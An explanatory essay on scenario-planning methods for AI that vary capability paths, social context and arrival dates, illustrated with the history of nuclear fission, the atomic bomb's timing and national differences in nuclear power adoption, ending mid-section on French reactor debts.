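# Scenario methods that combine AI capability paths, social context and timing

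## What these scenarios vary and how to frame an exercise

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can forecast the future with confidence. Planners write several descriptions of how the world might look in some later year, then work out how a choice they face today would turn out in each. Armed forces, oil companies and governments have used such methods since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers and officials have recently applied them to artificial intelligence.

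Scenarios about AI can vary what AI systems become able to do, what sort of society or organisation they enter, and when they arrive. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue for writing separate sets of scenarios for AI capabilities and social context before combining them (their "dual approach"). They introduce timing by asking what would have happened if the atomic bomb had been ready in the early 1930s.

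### Scenarios, forecasts and wargames

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, written to help people prepare for that future, not to predict it. The strategist Herman Kahn, who brought the word into planning, meant something close to a plot outline. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) describes a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events, set out in some detail, that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Later writers add that scenarios come in sets. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) found that futures researchers agree on the definition more than they tend to claim, and that part of the definition is that each scenario is one of several meaningful alternatives. Without alternatives, a planner has nothing to compare a scenario with, however detailed it is.

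A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, usually of one quantity and often with a range or a probability attached. People blur the difference between forecasts and scenarios when they run a forecast with high, middle and low assumptions and call the results scenarios. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives the example of an oil price of 20 or 40 dollars a barrel in 2010. Only the price differs between the two cases, so a reader doesn't learn why it would be one or the other. The UK's Government Office for Science points out in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that users of a forecasting model can change its assumptions, but the model still rests on a fixed picture of how the whole system works. Scenario writers start from the suspicion that the system itself may change.

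Unlike a scenario, whose author decides how the story goes, a wargame has an open ending. The wargame designer Perla (2007), in *Wargaming and analysis*, defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which human players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions in turn. This definition excludes field exercises and computer simulations without players. Perla lists a scenario among the ingredients of a wargame, along with the rules, models and players.

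### Capability, adoption and impact

A program could read everything a university publishes and group the papers by subject, even where two departments use different words for the same thing. Virmajoki and Laakkonen use software of this kind as their worked illustration. Its capability is what it can do, such as showing a soil chemist and an economist that they are working on the same problem. Adoption is how many people use it and how much they let it decide, from suggesting partners to handing out grant money. Impact is what follows, such as joint projects that would not otherwise have existed.

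None of these guarantees the next. The university may own an excellent program that nobody uses. Or everyone may use it and find promising partners, then go back to working alone because promotion committees reward papers in one's own discipline. Virmajoki and Laakkonen conclude that even the most capable tool would do little in universities whose departments stay closed to one another. They reason from one university's experience with cross-department funding and did not measure the effects of such software, so their conclusion is best taken as an illustration of how one can occur without the next. The UK Government Office for Science faced the same problem in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). After reviewers' comments, the team separated job losses from adoption so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects employment.

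A capability trajectory is a path of what AI systems can do over time, described separately from who uses them and to what effect. A context scenario describes the society, institution or group that AI might enter, and is written first, without assuming a particular AI path. The arrival date is the year, or range of years, in which some system first reaches a stated level of capability. The level needs to be stated because two experts whose dates for "human-level AI" are ten years apart may have different levels in mind. The arrival date is also different from the date of adoption. The university's program could exist in 2028 and go unused until 2035.

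### Where the method came from

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces scenario planning to Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, in the 1950s, though Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, date it to the 1960s. Kahn laid out different routes to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Companies adopted the method when they lost faith in forecasts. According to Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, many corporate planners at the end of the 1960s thought their firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never arrive. Energy companies, for example, had followed growth forecasts into chemicals and nuclear power and ended up with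 chronic overcapacity. The best-known company to adopt scenarios was the oil company Shell, whose senior executives received their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Pierre Wack, who joined the effort around then, pressed executives to give up the belief that the supply of oil was infinite. In its anniversary history, Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with establishing its reputation in the field. The oil crises of that decade, which Shell's planners had to some extent envisaged, did much to improve the method's reputation.

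The most common form of the method, "intuitive logics", grew out of Shell's practice and usually turns two uncertainties into four stories. Workshop participants list what is driving change in their field and chart each item by its importance and the uncertainty of its outcome. The items that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and the Government Office for Science advises starting with at least ten. The group restates each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, such as high and steady productivity growth and low and fluctuating growth. Organisers who follow the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* worksheet then sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and have everyone vote for the most important line in each. The two winning lines become the axes of a square divided into quarters. Participants describe work, schooling, politics and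 daily life in each quarter, name it, and write it up as a story.

The two axes need to be independent, or some of the quarters will describe nearly the same world. One British project on how society might change by 2050 used economic growth and technical progress as one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions as the other, which produced futures with names such as "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society". This two-axis method is popular, perhaps too popular. The review *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) lists it among more than two dozen techniques and laments that most practitioners do not know there are others. The method is also limited for AI, because two axes can cover the technology and the society, but adding the date when the technology reaches the society means giving up one of them.

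### Why both the technology and the setting have to vary

Many AI scenario sets vary only one thing. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites the economist Korinek's three scenarios: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) in about twenty years, and the same in about five. Such a set is quick to write and easy to explain, but every difference between its stories comes from the technology, because they all take place in the same society, which the writers usually don't describe.

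The university example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that the number of joint projects between departments each year came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Departments stay apart | 10 | 12 |
| Departments share money and staff | 20 | 50 |

An analyst who varies only the technology and assumes that departments stay apart sees only the top row and concludes that the program adds 2 projects a year. A colleague who assumes the reformed university sees only the bottom row and concludes that it adds 30. Both calculate correctly, but neither can tell that they disagree because of their assumptions about the university. Varying only the society creates a similar problem. Reform adds 10 projects in the left column and 38 in the right, and someone who looks at one column cannot tell how much of the gain depends on the program.

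With all four cells, the total gain can be divided by cause. Going from the worst cell to the best adds 40 projects. The program alone accounts for 2 of them and reform alone for 10, while the remaining 28 appear only where both are present. Timing also affects which row applies. If the university reforms in 2032, a program that arrives in 2028 spends its first four years in the top row, while one that arrives in 2033 starts in the bottom row.

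The people who write a scenario choose its numbers, so a table like this can only show what they already believe about how technology and society interact. It can't prove that the setting always matters so much. If the program added the same 10 projects at either university, one could study technology and society separately and add up the results. Varying both is worthwhile only if the two really interact, which has to be judged from history and evidence. Filling in the full table does require the writers to state their belief for each cell, so that other people can dispute it.

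Interactions can also reverse a preference. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who, considering each question separately, would prefer general AI in twenty years rather than five, and would prefer that making it safe be easy rather than hard. But if making it safe is easy, the same person might want general AI sooner.

### Framing the exercise

Before anyone writes a scenario, the group has to choose the decision that the exercise will inform, and it should be one that somebody could really take. For example, a university might ask "Should we move a tenth of our internal research budget into projects that require several departments to take part?" rather than explore a topic like "the future of AI in universities." A specific decision helps the group identify which uncertainties matter, because those are the ones that could change the answer.

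The next step is to identify the decision-maker, because that determines what belongs in the scenarios. Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change something another has to take as given. Virmajoki and Laakkonen's illustration shows how easily the two can be confused. Their table crosses the presence or absence of advanced clustering software with the presence or absence of a push for interdisciplinary work. For a company thinking of selling the software, that push is part of the context. But the head of the university may be the one deciding whether to make the push, and using the same table would mean testing that decision against futures in which it had already been made.

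The end year should depend on how long the decision binds. A budget that the university can revise every spring needs a shorter view than a building. The Government Office for Science recommends looking past the next election and says scenarios should look at least five years ahead, and normally at least ten to twenty. Its own AI scenarios, published in June 2026 with an end year of 2030, fall short of the five-year minimum. That choice is defensible because a distant end year is meant to allow time for the world to change in kind, and with AI four years may be enough. The group picks one end year for the whole set of scenarios, while the arrival date varies between scenarios and in some may fall after the end year.

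Scenarios also vary in the scale of their context, which Virmajoki and Laakkonen allow to range from the whole world down to a small group. Too narrow a scale hides the changes that matter most. The Government Office for Science warns that people who study the future of the car will miss what happens to other ways of travelling, and asks whether the real subject is transport or mobility. If the scale is too wide, the scenarios become stories about world politics from which a university can conclude nothing. A workable rule is to set the context one level above the decision-maker, which for a university is the national system of funders, rival institutions and students.

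Whatever lies outside that boundary, the group holds fixed, and it should write down what it is holding. Everything on the list is in effect a forecast of no change. If the university assumes that its student numbers will stay level in every scenario, it has bet on that in every scenario. A finished frame might read: *the university's leadership decides in 2027 whether to move a tenth of its research budget into cross-department projects; the end year is 2037; the context is the national university system; student numbers and the university's public status stay as they are.*

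Scenarios normally leave out the decision-maker's own future policy as well, because they are used to compare policy options, and each option must be tested against the same background. If a scenario turns out well because it assumes a wise policy, testing that policy in it counts the benefit twice, and testing a rival policy in it makes no sense. The British AI scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government for this reason, though other countries and companies still act in them.

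When a scenario leaves out new government decisions, readers can be misled if they take it for a prediction. A story in which millions lose their jobs and the government does nothing is a baseline for testing. The omission can also exclude something important. The Government Office for Science concedes that public trust might prove one of the strongest influences on adoption, particularly if it led to government intervention, which its scenarios exclude. Leaving out new decisions does not mean repealing existing laws, so the frame should state which existing commitments continue. The rule does not apply when a group is using stories to agree on a future it wants, because the group's own actions are then the subject.

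### When a forecast or a wargame serves better

A forecast takes less work than a scenario exercise and gives better results when the horizon is short, the past record is long and the system is stable. For example, a university deciding how many beds to provide next autumn can forecast demand from ten years of enrolment figures. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, acknowledged that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the steady 1950s and 1960s, but wrote that errors became more frequent and occasionally enormous from the early 1970s.

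AI questions often lack the stable record that forecasters want. Convergence Analysis points to a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, found better results. Scenarios still require forecasting, because when an option works in two futures out of four, someone has to judge which two are likelier. Surveys of experts are an obvious place to start for the arrival date, but Avin (2024) cautions in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that a survey shows what experts believe and not why, and that they may all be wrong in the same way.

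A wargame is the better choice when the outcome depends on how people react to one another, such as when a rival responds to a new weapon or two governments bargain over inspections. The US Army War College's *Wargame Handbook* (2015) notes that players often have to make decisions nobody had anticipated, and a lone author is unlikely to think of those. Perla recalls a game based on chess in which his teammate knew that at least one opponent was a serious, rated player, guessed that he would play it like ordinary chess, and beat him with an unorthodox attack in three or four moves. A table of uncertainties would not have included that. But the result depended on who was playing, and nobody could rerun the game to check it, because players learn from the first run. For technical questions, such as how fast a capability will improve, Perla would recommend other tools.

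## How much the arrival date of nuclear weapons mattered

Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue for treating timing as a separate variable, based on a hypothetical atomic bomb that arrives a decade or more before Hiroshima. To judge their argument, we need to know the real dates and have some idea of which ones could easily have been different.

### From Rome to Hiroshima

James Chadwick identified the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel them, and physicists could use them to probe it. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron an atom absorbs releases more neutrons. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence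 Research Institute's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

Also in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at one element after another. When they reached uranium, the heaviest element then known, they split some of its nuclei but believed they had made heavier elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin showed that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92. Within weeks, their colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was breaking in two, and they named the process fission.

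*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides the American effort that followed into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. A letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 led to a committee with little money. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, wrote a memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb could work. The British MAUD committee followed it up and concluded in mid-1941 that such a bomb was much easier to build than the Americans supposed. The head of the American committee filed the British report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington.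 The full Manhattan Project began in 1942. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

The American programme cost 1.83 billion dollars up to that point. Ord puts peak spending, in 1944, at about 0.4 percent of GDP and the total at about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP. The United States was then spending as much on the rest of the war every nine days.

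### Why nobody recognised fission in 1934

Physicists were sure that a neutron could not knock anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. Pearson (2015) traces much of this confidence to George Gamow's 1928 theory of how a fragment escapes through the electrical barrier around a nucleus. In Gamow's theory, the chance of escape falls exponentially as Z₁Z₂/√Q grows, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the charges of the two pieces and Q is the energy released. The product of the charges is 2 × 90 = 180 when an alpha particle leaves uranium, and 46 × 46 = 2,116 when the nucleus splits into equal halves. Splitting in half releases more energy, which makes escape easier, but not enough to offset the larger product. By this calculation, slow neutrons would split uranium in half 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as often as they would eject an alpha particle.

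The calculation assumed that the neutron struck one cluster of particles and left the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. Niels Bohr proposed in 1936 that the neutron instead shares its energy with the whole nucleus. Meitner and Frisch added that a nucleus excited in this way might wobble like a drop of liquid, stretch and pinch in two. The physicists of 1934 were right that the process they considered was impossible, but a different process was taking place in their uranium.

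Fermi's group also had bad luck. Emilio Segrè, one of its members, recalled in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that they had expected element 93 to behave like rhenium. Technetium, a fission product that nobody had yet discovered, does behave like rhenium. In another experiment, the group looked for alpha particles from irradiated uranium and covered the sample with aluminium foil to block the ones that uranium gives off anyway. The foil also stopped the fission fragments, which would have produced huge pulses in the detector.

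One chemist, Ida Noddack, suggested the answer in 1934, when she wrote that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. The groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew of her article, but she proposed no mechanism and did no experiment, and an earlier mistaken claim to have discovered an element had hurt her credibility. Segrè thought that if any of them had grasped her point, they could easily have found fission in 1935. According to Pearson, Segrè's colleague Edoardo Amaldi also thought 1935 possible. Pearson adds that the simple experiment Frisch used to confirm fission in January 1939 would have been no harder four years earlier.

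Participants tend to find the discovery easy in retrospect, but Segrè was not sure that his group would have understood the big pulses if they had seen them. Researchers in Zurich apparently did see them and blamed the detector. Still, there were several separate near misses. Strassmann reported signs of barium in 1936, and Meitner told him to throw the results away. With so many laboratories so close, a discovery in 1935 or 1936 is easier to imagine than one much later than 1938. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes Lawrence's view that an American, Philip Abelson, would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had kept it to themselves.

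### Rules for moving the bomb

In Virmajoki and Laakkonen's thought experiment, the bomb arrives during the Great Depression, when extremist movements are growing and the League of Nations cannot stop aggression. Hitler's Germany might have sought the weapon as part of its rearmament, and Japan as a way to dominate its region. Short and devastating atomic wars might have followed, or governments might have been frightened into a new kind of diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't choose between these outcomes and are confident only that the following decades would have been drastically different.

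This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past event been different. Virmajoki and Laakkonen respond to the standard complaint that such claims are mere speculation, since nobody can have direct evidence of events that did not occur. If nobody can tell a plausible alternative from a far-fetched one either, then using it to think about the future means basing one guess on another. They reply that a careful author can keep a thought experiment under control. Counterfactuals are also part of ordinary causal claims. Anyone who says that the war sped up the bomb is already claiming that it would have come later without the war, so historians who gave up counterfactuals would have to stop making most claims about causes.

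A careful counterfactual should make the smallest change that serves its purpose, preferably one that nearly happened. Leaving off a piece of foil qualifies, but giving every great power a finished bomb doesn't. Anything else the change requires must be consistent with the history left unchanged. The chain of consequences should also be short, because uncertainty accumulates quickly. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance.

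The last rule also partly answers a stronger objection. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, calls history a chaotic system in which nobody can remove one variable and know the result. He still uses counterfactuals to find out which causes mattered, but keeps to questions close to actual events, such as whether the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. There is limited evidence on such questions, because by Ord's count five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war, under different conditions. There is no comparable evidence for how the whole century would have gone.

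Under these rules, a bomb in the early 1930s is too early. The Americans needed six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working weapon. At that pace, a bomb at the start of 1933 would have required the discovery of fission by mid-1926, six years before Chadwick identified the neutron. The scenario's author would have to change a decade of the history of physics, and nobody knows what else would change with it.

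Discovering fission in early 1935 is a much smaller change. At the American pace, it would have led to a bomb in about mid-1941, in the middle of the war. A government that committed itself at once might have had one by 1939, but only by doing in months the research that took the Allies three years. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, think a well-funded programme could have done that work much faster than the Allies did.

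### Who could have paid, and who had the scientists

American output in 1933 was about 57 billion dollars. The Manhattan Project would have cost roughly 3 percent of that, about four times its share of output during the war, or somewhat less after allowing for wartime inflation. A rich country could have afforded that over several years.

The Project built one kind of bomb from uranium-235 and another from plutonium, because the Americans were in a hurry and paid for both routes. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, while plutonium is an artificial element made in reactors. The plutonium route was cheaper. According to Popp and colleagues, the plutonium works at Hanford and the design laboratory at Los Alamos together cost about 464 million dollars to the end of 1945, which is less than 1 percent of US output even in 1933. But this route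 needed more science. Researchers first made plutonium in 1940 and 1941 using a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and as late as 1939 only fourteen cyclotrons were operating in the world. Nobody in the mid-1930s could have known that plutonium would work.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee came to use almost 1 percent of American electricity, and Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940, but rate the chance as very low. Ord takes a higher view of Germany's means, writing that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans did on the bomb. The later paper puts the V-2 at 2 billion marks, or 0.8 billion dollars at 2.5 marks to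 the dollar, which is less than half the cost of the American programme. Relative to the smaller German economy, though, the V-2 was about as heavy a burden, so Germany could and did pay for a project of that relative size. These are wartime figures. A peacetime programme in the 1930s would have faced neither air raids nor a deadline, but it would also have lacked the spending of a war economy.

A Depression government may have been able to pay for nuclear weapons, but it is less clear that it would have chosen to. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing. A government might have spent a fortune on an untried idea and found that it had spent too little, or that the weapon did not work.

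More money also could not have overcome the shortage of physicists. Research accounted for only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, but Ord points out that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists in the time available. If the bomb had been possible a few years earlier, different countries would have had the physicists to build it. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated, and several of them later worked on the Allied bomb. In 1935 this emigration was still under way. Meitner did not leave Berlin until July 1938, and Fermi worked in Mussolini's Italy until the end of that year. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in *On the Discovery of Fission*, published in Inference, that he is glad Fermi's group missed fission, because the Americans might not have won a race for the bomb that started so early.

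What would have followed is much less clear. Pearson thinks the war would almost certainly have taken a different form if fission had been discovered even two years earlier. The left column below lists the outcomes he mentions, and the right column lists the conditions each one seems to need.

| Possible outcome of an earlier discovery | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The war turns nuclear sooner | One side has bombs and does not fear an answer in kind |
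| Fear of the bomb prevents the war, and the Nazi regime survives | Each side believes the other has bombs or soon will |
| Fear of the bomb brings the war on sooner | Each side can find and destroy the other's unfinished plants with ordinary bombs |

The last two differ only slightly. Two sides that have both finished their bombs may deter each other, but if one is still a year from finishing, the other has a reason to attack at once. So even someone who knew that fission would come in 1935 could not have said whether it would make the war more or less likely.

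### A bomb in the 1950s

The bomb could also have arrived later. Belfield (2022, *Are you really in a race?*) argues that the scientists who campaigned for the bomb and worked on it brought it forward, perhaps by a decade. They believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942. Belfield reasons that the United States would have found it harder after the war to justify spending 0.4 percent of its economic output on the bomb, and that the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only because of its spies. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, Stalin, who died in March 1953, would no longer have been an obstacle to international control.

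How much of this holds depends first on which advocacy one means. Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's famous letter mattered much. By early 1941 the committee it led to had failed to convince senior officials that a bomb was worth building, and the British conclusion, which Oliphant carried across the Atlantic, changed their minds. Grace's study also finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. In *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Ruzza changes one link at a time in the chain of events around the letter, so that Einstein refuses to sign, the go-between fails to reach Roosevelt, or Roosevelt is unimpressed. Each time he concludes that the change was unlikely or that the campaigners would have found another way. This is a good example of the smallest-change rule, but if Wellerstein is right, the link to change is Oliphant's flight rather than any link in the chain around the letter.

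Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the push from Britain. This supports the claim that the bomb could have been delayed, but not that the delay could have lasted ten years, which Belfield presents only as plausible. There are also reasons to doubt that a later bomb would have been better. Belfield himself notes that a lack of American interest was one reason the early proposals for international control failed, and Ruzza suspects that the Cold War might have turned into open war without nuclear weapons.

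A commenter on Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight, since scientists who faced even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb were right to hurry. Belfield largely agrees, but he maintains that better intelligence in 1942 would have been very valuable. He also finds it significant that the work continued after the Allies learned there was no German bomb project to deter. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned when he heard this in late 1944.

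### The war set the date as well

All these attempts to change the bomb's arrival date face the same difficulty, which is that the war was both part of the context in which the bomb arrived and a large part of why it arrived when it did. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, names fear of a German weapon as the original motive for both the American and the British programmes. The United States spent about 15 million dollars in its three years of minor commitment and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The managers wanted the bombs before the fighting ended and paid for several methods at once to make sure of it. Without the war, there would have been much less hurry.

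Virmajoki and Laakkonen mention that the war sped up the work, but their thought experiment moves the finished bomb to another decade as though its date could be chosen freely. A scenario writer can move a discovery fairly freely. Whether somebody recognised fission in 1935 or in 1938 depended mostly on the foil used in experiments, chemistry and who took Noddack seriously, and had little to do with politics. But the time from discovery to weapon depended on how frightened governments were and how much they would spend, so a writer who moves the finished technology has to say who paid for it and why. A bomb in 1935 implies that some government was already willing to make an enormous effort in peacetime, so other things about that world would also differ from the real 1930s.

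Small shifts in date avoid most of these problems and can still matter enormously. In *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*, Melber (2023) considers whether American atomic bombs would have destroyed German cities if Germany had not surrendered in May 1945. The first test came ten weeks after the surrender. If the bomb had been ready a year earlier, or Germany had held out until the autumn, the first target could have been Germany, whose supposed bomb programme had prompted the American one. Neither change requires altering the history of physics or the Depression, so this case seems a better argument for the importance of timing than a bomb in the early 1930s.

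### Where the comparison with AI holds

Virmajoki and Laakkonen compare atomic technology and AI on pace of development, military and civilian use, effects on international power, ethics and public fear, and find a parallel in each. These categories are so broad that aviation would match AI about as well. However, their main claim doesn't depend on the parallels. If the effects of one major technology depended on when and where it arrived, planners have reason to check whether the same is true of another, even if the two have little in common.

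Some of Ord's lessons apply more directly to AI. One of the most valuable secrets about the bomb was that it could be built, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima showed this. An AI developer that demonstrates a new ability likewise shows its rivals that it is achievable. Secrecy can also reveal a project, as in 1940, when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. Belfield suggests watching for AI researchers who do the same. Ord also thinks that individuals may have shifted the date of the bomb by a year or more, as Oliphant probably did. If so, a forecast based only on budgets and past trends will be too confident about AI as well.

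How sudden an arrival looks also depends on the measure. Plutonium is about two million times as powerful by weight as the best earlier explosive. Explosive power per dollar made no such leap, and Ord thinks an extra bomb probably cost more than the same explosive power in TNT. An AI system might likewise improve suddenly on one test while the cost of getting useful work out of it falls only gradually.

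Writing in 2022, Ord noted limits to the comparison between AI and the bomb. The world was not on the brink of total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies and open academic groups might develop it, whereas governments had built the bomb. The first difference could change, and it matters most for the date because war brought the bomb forward. Belfield worries that a mistaken belief in a race could have a similar effect without a war. But he chose his cases to illustrate that danger, and he accepts that they cannot show how often governments overestimate their rivals. He also mentions that the United States underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build a bomb.

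A bomb also has an unusually clear arrival date, the day one first explodes, whereas AI systems improve gradually and people disagree about which level of capability counts. Each bomb needed kilograms of material from enormous plants, while a developer can copy a finished AI model onto as many computers as it can afford. A handful of officials decided to use the bomb, and it was dropped three weeks after the first test, but the use of AI depends on firms, schools, hospitals and millions of individuals, who may take years to adopt it or refuse. In that respect, civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison, because each power station needed people to want it, finance it and find a site.

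## How nuclear power fared in different countries

By the mid-1970s, power companies in France, the United States, West Germany and Japan were building similar light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. Today France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, the United States a little under a fifth, Japan less than a tenth and Germany none. Since the technology hardly differed, differences between the countries must explain most of this variation.

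Worldwide, nuclear power has survived but has not become the main source of electricity. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the industry outlet World Nuclear News (*Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*, 2026). Green, a critic of the industry, puts their share of the world's electricity at 8.8 percent, half the 1996 peak of 17.5 percent (*Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, 2026). The share fell even as output rose because total electricity use grew much faster. Renewables and nuclear had similar shares in 2000, but renewables now supply about 34 percent (Ritchie and Arriagada, *The world is getting more of its electricity from renewables*, 2026).

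### How light water took the lead

In the early 1950s, engineers had several reactor designs to choose from. Canadians preferred heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, while the British and French slowed neutrons with graphite and cooled the reactor with gas. Those designs could run on natural uranium. A light-water reactor needs more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, but the United States could already enrich uranium in the plants it had built for the bomb.

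The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose one cooled by pressurised water. Its submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover's team then adapted a reactor design for an aircraft carrier into a civilian power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributes the later dominance of light-water reactors largely to this head start, even though people considered other designs better.

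His argument depends on increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive the more often people have chosen it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a rival design costs 90, and each doubling of the number of plants of one design cuts the cost of the next by 10 percent. The eighth light-water plant then costs about 73. If the Navy and the government have paid for those eight, a power company compares roughly 73 with 90 and buys light water. The eighth plant of the rival design would cost only about 66, but no single company has a reason to pay for the first few. Each new order also gives buyers more operating experience with the leading design and trains more engineers and inspectors in it, so the gap widens.

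The US government paid for much of the early experience with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the war, and power reactors took around 40 percent of the Commission's research money, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). Congress also limited companies' liability for accidents. The department estimates, with great uncertainty, that this subsidy was worth at least as much through 2005 as the Commission's entire research budget for civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972. From 1963, the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, hoping to earn it back on later orders.

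By 1969, France had spent more than 100 billion francs (in 1998 money) on its own nuclear research and had three commercial gas-graphite reactors (Grubler 2009, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*). It still gave up that design in 1970 and bought a licence from Westinghouse.

It is harder to say whether the world locked in the wrong reactor, because nobody built the rival designs in comparable numbers. Britain stayed with gas cooling, and its experience was not encouraging. Construction of the Dungeness B station began in 1965, but it did not supply electricity until 1983.

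### France and the United States

French energy officials had already agreed on a large nuclear expansion when the oil shock of 1973 made it a national priority. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the country would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France had little oil or gas and an unusually short chain of command. A single state-owned company, Électricité de France, bought the reactors, and after mergers a single firm, Framatome, supplied the nuclear components. The government backed bulk orders and allowed design changes only between batches. Public opposition grew from 1975 to 1977, then faded after some demonstrations turned violent and people saw that nothing would change the policy.

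France built 58 light-water reactors this way and connected about 50 gigawatts to the grid between 1980 and 1990. By 2000 the reactors produced nearly 80 percent of the country's electricity. Grubler's figures show how the average building time changed as the designs changed.

| French reactors | Number built | Average building time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts, three batches | 34 | 63, 65 and 67 months |
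| 1,300 megawatts, two batches | 20 | 78 and 90 months |
| 1,500 megawatts, new French design | 4 | 126 months |

The first French reactors were modeled on the American plant at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Beaver Valley's owners began building a second reactor there in 1974, the same year the French began their second batch. The French reactors took about five and a half years on average, while the American one first produced power in 1987, thirteen years after work began.

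Dozens of American power companies ordered reactors separately, often to different designs, and each had to persuade regulators and lenders. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant properly, which delayed licences. After 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive, while the country still had plenty of coal. Power companies cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

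New orders for American reactors had already stopped by March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, although many people blame the industry's collapse on that accident. The accident did make things worse for plants under construction, because regulators then demanded changes to the unfinished buildings and required evacuation plans. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it at a cost of about 6 billion dollars but never ran it commercially, because the county refused to help plan an evacuation.

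French demand also fell short of forecasts. In 1973 a government commission predicted that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430. American utilities that made such errors cancelled their orders. The arrangement that let France build quickly also let Électricité de France keep ordering five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s. It ended up with too many plants, and its debts rose from about 100 billion francs at the start of the 1980s to some 230 billion by the end.

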